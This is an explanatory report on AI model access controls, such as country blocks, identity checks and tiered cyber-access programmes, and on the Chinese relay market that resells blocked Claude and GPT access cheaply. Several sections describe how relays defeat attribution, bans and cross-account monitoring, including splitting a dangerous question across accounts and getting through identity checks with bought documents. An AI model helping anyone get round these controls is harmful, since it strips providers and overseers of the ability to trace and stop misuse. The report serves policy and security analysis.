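# How restricted AI models are reached through cheap workarounds, and what the incidents show about access controls

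## What access controls on AI models are meant to do

An access control is any rule or technical check by which a developer decides who may use an AI model. Developers of the strongest models, such as Anthropic with its Claude family and OpenAI with its GPT family, keep them on servers that they or their cloud partners run. Customers reach the models through a website or an app, or through an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, monitor their use, and cut off their access later. A developer can't do any of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves.

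Providers refuse some customers because of where they are or who owns them. Anthropic, for example, does not sell to users in China or to companies elsewhere that Chinese firms control. Providers also restrict some models because of what the models can do, so even a domestic customer in good standing may have to apply and wait. These controls determine who can use a model. They do not cover what the model can access once someone gives it tools and a network connection, which is a separate problem with its own failures.

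### Dual-use

A dual-use model is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The clearest cases come from computer security. In early 2026 Anthropic ran an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, over widely used software. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they fixed the flaw. An attacker with the same model could have run the same search, found it and kept it secret.

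It is hard to police a model by looking at requests alone, because attackers and defenders can ask for the same thing. A security team may request a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be abused, to confirm that the flaw is real. An intruder may use identical words to get an exploit for a break-in. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to make Mythos-level cyber skill generally available. The main reason for access controls is that developers need to know who is asking when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose.

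Biology has the same problem, though less clearly. Anthropic's own scientists used an unrestricted later version, Mythos 5, to speed up protein design roughly tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The model chose binding sites, the places where a designed protein attaches to its target, and recovered from software errors without help. These skills are valuable for making medicines, but someone could also use them to make a weapon. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns only in general terms that such capabilities could help create dangerous weapons. The biological case therefore rests more on judgement than the cyber case, where the flaw a defender finds is already most of what an attacker needs.

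### The layers a would-be user meets

Anthropic is a good example because its country controls are the most rigorous, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has followed the Chinese market for American models since 2025.

The outermost layer is the country block. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries, and China is not on it. The block relies on where a connection appears to come from, which reveals little about the person using it, so at sign-up Anthropic also asks for a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. These checks still concern geography, since they establish that somebody has a phone line and a bank account in a permitted place.

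Until September 2025, a Chinese company could honestly satisfy all of Anthropic's access controls by signing up through a subsidiary abroad. Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* recorded that Anthropic allowed this at the time. Anthropic ended the practice with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not sell, wherever that organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. For example, a Singapore firm is excluded if its parent is a holding company owned by a Beijing firm. Since majority ownership is only one form of control, the rule's wording could also cover a smaller stake that carries control.

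Anthropic justified the rule by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that staff abroad cannot easily refuse. It also said such companies could use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. TRT World quoted one observer who called the rule the first formal public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rule could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

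Anthropic looks at who owns the customer, while OpenAI and Google look mainly at where the customer is and what it does with the model. As of July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's comparison, OpenAI restricted access in mainland China and Hong Kong but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believed it could enforce its protections. In June, OpenAI also suspended API users with ties to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google permitted its services in Singapore and Hong Kong, under usage policies that ban distillation. These restrictions are company policy, and US export law at that point did not stop a Chinese parent company from getting AI services through a foreign subsidiary.

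In April 2026 Anthropic added a know-your-customer (KYC) identity check. Users asked to verify must present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, phone-based IDs or student cards, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations must also supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check and holds the images. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, linked the move to growing abuse by cybercriminals and to emerging rules on user accountability.

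Only some users see the check, which appears when they open certain capabilities or when Anthropic's routine integrity checks select their account. Qian writes in her acknowledgements that she still uses Claude from mainland China and has never triggered the check. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a selective check can't stop users who never encounter it.

The next control is the approved-customer list, which restricts access to particular capabilities without affecting ordinary use. Anthropic's list for security work is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes its terms as of the start of December.

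| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

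Applicants go through the identity check and then describe their security work. For Red Team Access they must also attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices, and show evidence such as testing accreditations or a record of published vulnerabilities. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys (the secret strings that let software act for an account) at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it stops accepting them for that tier. Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model on behalf of clients, and under the managed-service terms those clients may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anyone who serves clients without permission can lose access.

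Some applicants fail for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic said in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it weighs the risk that a customer might divert the capabilities or be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This applies the reasoning behind the ownership rule case by case.

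Monitoring and bans come last and continue for as long as the customer uses the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how safeguards for Anthropic's newest models look for patterns of misuse across many requests. Most customers must accept 30 days of data retention for this purpose. A system called Clio searches for patterns across accounts. In Qian's example, it found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. People who think a ban was a mistake can appeal.

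### Country-blocked and held-back models

Reports about "banned" American models often confuse two kinds of restriction. A country-blocked model is on general sale, but its developer refuses to supply it to certain countries or to companies whose owners are based there. A held-back model is available only to selected organisations because of what it can do, and it may be a version of a public model with fewer safeguards.

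Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards and different rules about who can use them. Fable is broadly available, though a developer in Shanghai cannot sign up for it as an American developer can. Its classifiers, which are automatic filters, block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Help Net Security reports that an older model answers blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it to vetted users.

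The arrangement began with Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had decided against general release of Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before other developers released models with similar capabilities, possibly without safeguards. In June it estimated that this would happen in six to twelve months. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

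Access then widened quickly. Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic described it as the same model as the public Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Customers lost access to both models for a few weeks after a US government directive of June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access and opened the other tiers to applicants. The latest expansion, on November 30, added verified US public-sector defenders (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

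The biology side started more narrowly. Around the release of Fable 5.1, R&D World described an invitation-only programme for selected US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply.

The meaning of "held back" changed between April and December. In April, only roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic had picked had access. By December, an independent bug hunter on a paid personal plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, by providing a photo ID and a description of their work.

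OpenAI similarly gave the public and selected testers different versions of its flagship model. On September 1, 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale, and that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name.

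OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. This was one of two tiers for approved defenders that it had introduced in August with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The higher tier, Red, was already the only way to get the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber (McCann, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, 2026). A successor seems to have existed by November, since Anthropic's benchmark comparison for Mythos 5.2 lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" separately from Astra. According to Business Today, Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30.

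### Three tests of a control

An effective access control must keep barred users out, let the provider trace activity on the model to a person or an organisation, and ensure that users lose something when they are banned.

Besides keeping people out, access controls are meant to support monitoring, which depends on attributing requests to users and on bans having consequences. According to Qian, a provider that flags a harmful request assumes that it can trace the request to an identifiable actor, and a provider that suspends an account assumes that the user behind it has lost something. A relay, which is a server that passes a customer's requests to a model through accounts that are not the customer's own, undermines both assumptions. The provider sees the relay's address and account but not the person who typed the request. If the provider bans the account, the relay's suppliers can have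 a replacement running within hours, and the customer may barely notice.

The layers are very unequal by this measure. A country block is only meant to keep people out. Phone and card checks add a slight obstacle, since a banned user needs a new number and a new card. The ownership rule ties a company to its parent, provided that the ownership records are truthful. The identity check is meant to do more. A person has one face and few passports, so a ban on a verified person should last, but only if the person who shows the passport is also the person who uses the account. The approved-customer list is the strongest layer in theory. Anthropic knows the organisation, limits the seats in the higher tiers and can withdraw a tool that the customer's business may depend on, so the customer has good reason not to let others use its access.

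Qian argues that the workarounds for a country block are structurally the same as those a terrorist might use to reach a frontier model without leaving a trace. This seems right for models on general sale, and it is the best reason to care when a student in Shanghai bypasses a block just to get help with her code. Her use may be harmless, but the route she takes also hides everyone else who uses it.

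The argument does not automatically apply to held-back models. Suppose the student pays a relay and really gets Fable 5.2. She has got past the country block and the sign-up checks, and the relay may have handled an identity check for her. If she asks for an exploit, the classifiers should still block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, because they apply to every ordinary Fable account. To reach Mythos, she would need a relay that held an account with a Mythos grant, and the owner would risk that account by serving her.

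Widespread use of Claude in China is good evidence that the country block is weak, but by itself it reveals little about how well access to Mythos is controlled. Judging the controls on a restricted model requires evidence from the people and systems with approved access to it. Mythos Preview did leak that way, through a contractor. Since October, the controls on Mythos and on the models on general sale have also overlapped more. Individuals can now qualify for Defense Access, so a weakness in the identity check matters for both, although Anthropic still reserves exploit development for organisations in the higher tiers.

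## How relay servers resell blocked models

A relay's operator holds accounts with a model's developer, often a great many, and sells use of them by the token, the small unit of text that providers bill by. Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station" (中转站).

In April 2026 the White House warned that Chinese entities were copying American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", and Anthropic had described a similar network in February. Qian thinks both misread the trade, because they treat relays as something a few Chinese AI labs built to copy models. The customers she describes include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, and the operators do business in the open.

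### The path of one request

The student in Shanghai who wants Claude to fix a bug in her code starts by buying credit from a relay, which she can pay for in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40% of the 100 relays it surveyed also took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. The relay then issues her a key of its own. Anthropic has no record of that key, or of her name, phone number or payment.

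Her coding tool then sends its request to the relay's server, which is outside China. She doesn't need an overseas card or a VPN, the usual tool for disguising where a connection comes from. At this point the relay can see her internet address and everything in the request, which may include whole files from her project, while Anthropic can see nothing.

Next the relay replaces her key with the credentials of one of its own accounts. Matt Lenhard, an engineer, ran into this kind of abuse while working on an AI gateway. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), he writes that the software draws a key from a pool for every request, forwards the request, and charges the customer's balance for the usage. The student's second request may therefore go through a different account from her first, and a single account may handle requests from many customers.

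When the request reaches Anthropic, the company sees an account that passed the sign-up checks, an address in a country it serves, and the full text of what the student asked, which its classifiers can still check. Comments written in Chinese might hint at where she is, though many people write Chinese in countries Anthropic serves. Her usage counts towards the country where the relay's traffic exits. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026, but many technology firms there use Claude legitimately, so the ranking is only a hint of relay traffic.

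Anthropic also loses the ability to link one person's requests. Suppose a user splits a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking parts and a relay sends each part through a different account. Each account then shows one innocent question among hundreds of unrelated ones. Qian points out that Clio, which caught the spam accounts by their similar prompts, would have much less evidence to work with. The non-profit MITRE, which catalogues attackers' techniques, lists the practice in *AI Service Proxies* and likewise attributes the difficulty to commercial relays mixing traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms.

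Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their requests over Anthropic's own API and outside cloud services that also offer Claude. When a request arrives through a cloud service, that company holds some of the evidence about the account, and Anthropic would need its help to combine the evidence.

Claude's answer goes back to the relay, which then sends an answer to the student. Anthropic cannot see whether that answer is the one Claude wrote. The student cannot tell which model wrote it either, so a relay can easily sell her a cheaper model's output. The relay's operator can also keep both sides of the exchange, since they pass through its server.

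*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence agency, had warned developers about that last risk. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry said that some platforms kept user data on their servers and that weak security raised the risk of leaks and illicit data trading. The ministry worries about who is reading Chinese companies' code, while Anthropic dislikes the relay servers because it does not know who is using its model through them.

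### Who supplies a relay

A relay's operator rarely creates the accounts it uses. According to Qian, account merchants register or acquire Anthropic accounts in bulk. Other businesses supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up, payment cards that let someone inside China pay an overseas bill, and people or forged documents to get through identity checks. Reverse engineers study Anthropic's software for shortcuts and for changes in how it detects abuse.

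The operator buys these inputs and turns them into a service. Day to day, it retires accounts before Anthropic flags them, spreads the load over the rest, collects payment and adapts when detection improves. Lenhard describes another business between the merchants and the relay, the account pool, which gathers dozens or hundreds of accounts and offers them to relays through a single connection. The pool handles expired credentials and switches accounts when one fails, so the relay can concentrate on billing, customer support and price. Many operators run both a pool and a relay. Some pools also hold accounts for consumer apps built on the models, since any product that exposes a model can supply accounts.

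The customers include individual programmers, companies that use the relay for internal work, and app makers who build the model into their products. Secondary resellers also buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on shopping apps. Their buyers may be three or four businesses away from the account that reaches Anthropic, and may not know that a relay is involved.

Qian bases parts of this account on informal conversations and desk research, and Lenhard relies on his own tracking and a Chinese forum where operators discuss their business. Neither is a systematic survey. But the security firm Team Cymru found separate evidence of the same specialisation among the sponsors of a popular relay program. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that 15 of the program's 26 commercial sponsors sell access to models through relays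 and seven sell residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections so that it looks like a private person's. Two more sell accounts for AI services, and one runs a delivery network built for relay traffic. These businesses advertise to each other's customers, as one would expect if few of them handle every step themselves.

Some participants in the chain may commit crimes, while others may only breach a provider's terms of service. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists credit card theft and unauthorised ways around the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign internet traffic, as possible crimes. A merchant who resells the unused part of a subscription is in a very different legal position from one who opens accounts with stolen cards, yet both can supply the same pool.

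### Why closing one relay changes little

If Anthropic bans every account behind the student's relay and the operator gives up instead of buying replacements, the merchants can still sell accounts to other relays. The student can pick a new relay from public lists that rank them by current price and uptime. She may lose her unspent credit, and switching may take an afternoon. Qian calls the system resilient and modular because suspending an operator leaves the stock of accounts and the demand for them intact.

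Shutting down the relay servers would run into the same problem. Team Cymru found relays on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If the largest host expelled every relay, roughly nine in ten would keep running, and the expelled operators could rent servers elsewhere. The software is no easier to remove, because it is open source and other developers had made more than 8,000 copies of the most common program.

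An account merchant or a large pool looks like a better target than a single shopfront, because several relays may depend on it and its loss should cause wider outages. How long the outages would last depends on how quickly other suppliers could replace it, which neither Qian nor Lenhard measures.

The Chinese government could probably hurt the relay trade more than any American company could, since most customers pay through Chinese payment services and the sellers advertise on Chinese platforms. It already has legal grounds to act. Qian explains that an AI service in China must file with the authorities and pass a security assessment, which most relays skip. She also thinks Beijing is not especially motivated to cut its developers off from American models. Small operators usually go unpunished, while larger ones run a greater risk, so sellers have a reason to stay small. A trade split among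 many small firms is harder for Anthropic to shut down.

### Measuring the traffic

Team Cymru has published the largest count of relays so far. The firm scanned the internet for servers running relay software and looked at how much data flowed in and out of some of them. Markovic reports the results.

| What Team Cymru examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Eight days of scanning data | 10,867 confirmed relays, a count that later passed 80,000 |
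| A cluster of 304 relays at a few US hosting companies, over eight days in late August 2026 | More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 TB and downloaded more than 7 TB |
| 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API | About 81 GB sent and about 1.4 GB received |

The count of 80,000 may be too high as a measure of resale. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) explains that companies run the same kind of software for ordinary reasons, such as storing repeated answers to save on tokens. Some Chinese developers also run a private relay because they don't trust a stranger with their code. Cimpanu reports that Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. That is good evidence about those 100 servers, but it can't show what the rest of the 80,000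 do unless the firm drew the sample at random.

The count may also be too low. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs. Lenhard, who tracks a few dozen relays that sell to the public, found that almost all of them ran one of two other programs. His relays may be shopfronts, with Team Cymru mostly finding the account pools behind them, or each may have searched where their methods worked best. Either way, a scan that mainly finds one family of software will miss relays built on another. The jump from about 11,000 to more than 80,000 could also reflect either a growing market or a wider search.

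The 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong could represent more or fewer than 4,000 people. Hundreds of users in an office or university can share one address, as can all the customers of a secondary reseller who connect through its server. But one person who moves between home, a phone and a café may be counted three times.

Markovic does not say whether the 17 relays with direct connections to Anthropic belonged to the cluster of 304, so the 81 GB can't be treated as a share of the 14 TB. The count of 17 may also understate how many relays offer Claude, because a relay that gets its access from an account pool or a cloud service would not send traffic straight to Anthropic's API.

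These 17 relays sent 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic notes that the volume could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, which distillation requires. Ordinary programming with a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many small steps, also produces lopsided traffic. The agent typically resends the conversation and the relevant files at each step and often gets back only a few lines. If each step carries 200,000 tokens, or roughly 800 kilobytes of text, then 81 GB is about 100,000 steps. A hundred developers taking 150 steps a day would reach that total in a week. This estimate is rough, and the real requests may have been much shorter and more numerous. But it shows that neither the volume nor the ratio is enough to tell whether the traffic came from a lab copying Claude or from many programmers using it.

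Users of the larger cluster, by contrast, uploaded only about twice as much as they downloaded, which suggests that it carried more than coding sessions. Some relay software also handles image, video and audio models, and their outputs are far larger than text, which might explain the difference. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or responses on the relays that contacted Anthropic, so it could not confirm that they were used for distillation or any other purpose.

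### How large the market is

Nobody has reliable figures for the number of customers or how much they spend, and the evidence is a mixture of surveys and anecdotes. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* opens in an office building in Haidian, a Beijing district full of universities and technology companies. One occupant said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude. This is one person's count in the neighbourhood where such firms are most likely to gather, so it can't be extrapolated to the rest of Beijing. It does fit Qian's claim that the trade operates in public, since sellers who fear a raid don't usually rent offices in the same building as their competitors.

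Operators' own claims deserve more suspicion. One anonymous forum user quoted by Lenhard claimed 20 TB of traffic on the first day online. Team Cymru measured about 21 TB, counting both directions, across 304 relays in eight days. The claim could be true of an exceptional service, but it is a poor guide to typical traffic. Lenhard also observes that the market already has price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, which is better evidence of its maturity because anyone can check it.

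Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above their normal level in the days after American developers released new models. Curiosity about the new models is the obvious explanation, but the company says it cannot confirm this from its data. The data also excludes anyone who pays through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis describes the relays as a way around US export controls, but the student is bypassing Anthropic's own policy.

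All these figures concern China, so they can't show whether people in Russia or Iran depend on relays to the same extent or use some other route. Resale of model access also happens elsewhere. Google's security business Mandiant has seen criminal groups in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region hijack companies' access to AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Google has started to notice a division of labour there too. Some groups break in, and others run gateways that pool the access and resell it to criminals. Google calls these gateways "LLM Mixers", and they work much like the student's relay. Their customers may live in countries where the models are sold openly and use a gateway because it is cheap or hides them.

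### How lawful aggregators differ

A lawful aggregator does nearly the same technical job as a relay. OpenRouter, the best known, gives developers one connection to many companies' models and forwards each request to a provider that runs the chosen model, so they don't need a separate account with every provider. Qian contrasts such firms, which charge standard rates under transparent agreements, with relays that exist to evade a block.

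The provider behind an aggregator may not see the individual user either, but the aggregator is a known business customer that resells with the provider's permission. If a harmful request comes through, the provider can ask the aggregator which customer sent it and end the contract if the answer is unsatisfactory. With a relay, the name on the account may belong to someone who sold their login or never knew the account existed, so the provider has nobody to ask who sent the request.

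The lawful trade is large. A blogger who writes as gogoduck912 put OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in early 2026, up from $10 million the previous October. The blogger described SiliconFlow as the largest equivalent that complies with Chinese rules, with a claimed six million registered users. These are unaudited numbers from a personal blog, but they suggest many developers will pay for a single connection to many models even when they have no block to get around.

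Whether a relay is lawful depends on whose rules apply. The Ministry of State Security said China's relay market had both legitimate and unreliable operators, and criticised platforms that worked "without proper qualification". A relay could satisfy the ministry by registering and protecting its customers' data, but it would still break Anthropic's terms if it sold Claude to users in mainland China.

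An aggregator's customers have to trust what it tells them about the route, and that trust can be misplaced. Between July and November, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies, each containing a unique web link or a fake password. Any use of a link or password proved that someone had read the prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that people did use them, including some from requests that the hosts had promised not to store. Whoever read the prompts used planted cloud credentials for tens of thousands of API calls.

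OpenRouter said the breach did not involve its systems. It dropped three of the hosting companies, without naming them, and notified customers whose data might have leaked. It also withdrew 125 model connections from its no-storage option until they pass a check, some as a precaution, and began adopting the Dragos method to test where requests go. An aggregator may therefore be wrong for months about where its requests end up before anyone finds out. But OpenRouter knew which companies it had been sending prompts to and could stop. Its customers can also choose a host instead of accepting the default. The student in Shanghai can't choose the host, and she will probably never find out if her relay leaks her code.

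## Why blocked access is often sold below the official price

Qian found that relays usually undercut Anthropic by 70–90%, even though smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones. A smuggler has to buy the goods, get them past the barrier and risk punishment. Similarly, a relay operator who bought tokens from Anthropic at full price would have to resell them for more than Anthropic charges.

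Relays commonly charge 1 yuan for tokens officially priced at $1. At about 6.6 yuan to the dollar, that is 15 US cents, a discount of roughly 85%. The student in Shanghai would pay her relay about $15 for tokens that cost $100 through Anthropic's API.

A customer who buys discounted access probably wouldn't buy nearly as much at the full price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that developers set API prices with companies in mind, which can make access too expensive for students and individual researchers. A discount therefore attracts customers, but to afford it, the operator must be getting tokens for far less than the official price, delivering less than customers pay for, or making money from them in some other way.

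### How deep the discounts go

On June 28, 2026, Lenhard reported larger discounts than Qian had. He ranked 49 relays by discount from official prices, and the top ten had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. These are the cheapest relays on his list, so their discounts are compatible with Qian's range for an ordinary relay.

He also cites a package that cost 425 yuan and bought $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage. He describes this as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which can't be right, because it would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives a price of 0.13 yuan, or about 2 US cents, per dollar of usage, which is a discount of about 98%.

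Discounts may also differ between models. According to the technology blog Kocpc, a Reddit user who claimed to be a computer science student in China said that GPT access sold for 3–4% of the official price and Claude access for 10–20%. The user attributed the difference to Anthropic's stricter enforcement of its rules. If this single anonymous claim is right, a discount averaged over all of a relay's models would make Claude look cheaper than it is.

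The advertised rate also isn't always what the customer pays. Lenhard explains that relay software multiplies each customer's usage by a number the operator sets, then charges for the result, so credit that looks like $100 of tokens may run out early. Okta, which sells sign-in systems, examined relay advertisements in July 2026 and found that some sellers charge by the prompt and allow any number of tokens in each. Such a plan is good value for a programmer who sends whole files but poor value for someone who asks short questions.

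### Free credits and discounts

Model developers and cloud companies give new customers free usage, hoping they will become paying customers. Qian gives the example of the $5 of API credit that Anthropic has given to new accounts. At 85% off, a relay can sell that credit for 75 cents. The operator makes a profit only if each account costs less than 75 cents to get, which is a good reason to register accounts in bulk.

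Larger credits are worth more effort to obtain. One seller that Okta investigated openly attributed its low prices to pooling accounts with bonus credit on Amazon's cloud, which also offers Claude. It said it charged customers 5–15% of the official price. Amazon was offering new customers $100 in credit at the time, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Resold at a tenth of its value, $200 of credit brings in $20. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registration. A configuration mistake revealed that the business was small, with 881 users.

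A second seller told customers it could offer discounts because it had credit meant for startups. Google gives AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic gives between $25,000 and $100,000. A sample response in the seller's documentation carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, which fits the claim. However, Okta didn't find the identifier in responses when it tested the service. Startups have to apply for these credits, so the seller would have needed either a convincing application or a startup willing to give up its credit.

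Free credits are the best-documented source of cheap tokens, because the sellers' explanations match offers that anyone can look up. Sellers have a reason to give this explanation even when it is false, since a customer may accept tokens from a promotion but refuse tokens bought with a stolen card. But Okta also has evidence that doesn't rely on the sellers' claims. At one AI video company with a free trial, it counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses that were probably running bots. The most common email provider among the sign-ups was Chinese.

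Qian also lists corporate and educational discounts among the ways operators get cheap access. This is plausible because sellers used to undercutting official prices would quickly notice a student rate. In 2025 she found that many sellers on Chinese shopping apps had previously sold mobile game credit below the official price, using refund loopholes and gift cards bought in cheaper currencies. Her evidence comes from public discussions, though, and she doesn't estimate how much of the supply depends on discounts.

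She relies on the same discussions for her account of the resale of unused quota. A company that has prepaid for more usage than it needs before the credit expires gains by selling the remainder at almost any price.

### Splitting a flat-rate subscription

Anthropic charges API customers for every token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for an allowance that would cost far more at API prices. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* estimated that someone who used the full weekly allowance of a large Claude Max plan would get a discount of "probably over 10x" compared with the API.

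If the ratio is exactly ten, a $200-a-month Max plan contains $2,000 worth of tokens. A relay that sells all of them at 1 yuan per dollar takes in about $300, which leaves about $100 for its other costs and profit. An 85% discount is therefore possible without using stolen cards or selling customers' data, although the operator still breaks Anthropic's terms.

To cover the $200, the relay has to sell about two-thirds of the allowance. One person would rarely use that much every week. The LessWrong commenter guessed that many subscribers, like gym members, pay for more than they use, and that this helps Anthropic offer such a generous allowance. A relay uses more of the allowance by putting many customers on one plan and giving each an hourly quota. Anthropic loses API revenue from customers who would otherwise have paid for access, though many of the relay's customers would have bought nothing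 at the API price.

A subscription alone probably can't explain the deepest discounts. If a plan provides tokens worth ten times its fee, the operator pays 10 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens. The cheapest relay on Lenhard's list charges about 2 cents for the same amount. To break even at that price, the operator would need a plan worth about 45 times its fee. The ratio of ten is one person's estimate and may be too low, but the cheapest relays most likely have another source of tokens or income.

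### Stolen cards and unpaid bills

An operator who pays with someone else's card gets tokens for almost nothing and can profit even when selling them far below the official price. Qian describes part of the supply as coming from accounts opened with stolen or fraudulent cards. Lenhard adds that some operators use their own cards, then dispute the charges after using the tokens. Others load a prepaid card with a small sum, so the provider can't collect more than the card holds.

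Relays can also use models that other companies pay for. Lenhard writes that a customer-support chatbot without strict limits can end up answering a relay's traffic, at the expense of the company that runs the chatbot. A company also pays when a relay operator steals its API keys.

It is hard to tell how much of the market relies on this kind of fraud. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Lenhard's article relied mainly on a single Chinese forum thread. Lenhard has dealt with free-credit and chatbot abuse himself, so his account of those methods is better supported than his account of stolen cards. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* covers a separate discussion on the forum Hacker News, where participants also alleged that relays used stolen payment details but gave no evidence of how common this was. Card fraud against online services is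 common enough that some relays probably use it, but that doesn't make it the main reason for their low prices.

### Inflated token counts

A low price per token can still produce a high bill if the relay overstates the number of tokens. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending identical requests to 20 relays and to the official APIs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API.

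The researchers then checked whether customers paid for the extra tokens. Six of the 20 relays showed an account balance precise enough to compare with the reported usage, and at all six the deductions matched that usage to the cent. One of the six was among the five relays with surplus tokens, so its customers paid for them. The other four may have charged for the surplus too, but the researchers could not confirm it.

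A surplus of this size matters most on short requests. If the student sends a 1,000-token question through a relay with an 85% discount and the relay adds 4,200 tokens to the count, she pays for 5,200 tokens at 15% of the official price, so her real discount on the input is only 22%. If the relay adds 60,000 tokens, she pays more than nine times what Anthropic would have charged. On a 200,000-token coding request, the same 60,000 would reduce her discount only from 85% to about 80%. These figures assume that the relay adds a fixed amount to each request, which the study does not establish.

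A surplus can have innocent causes. A relay may add its own instructions to each request, which the model then has to process. Wu and colleagues could not see what the relays sent onwards, so they could not tell added text from a false count. Qian describes another innocent cause, the loss of stored text when a relay switches accounts between requests. Providers charge very little to reread text recently stored for the same account, and coding agents depend on this discount because they keep resending the same files. After a switch, the customer pays the ordinary rate for that text again.

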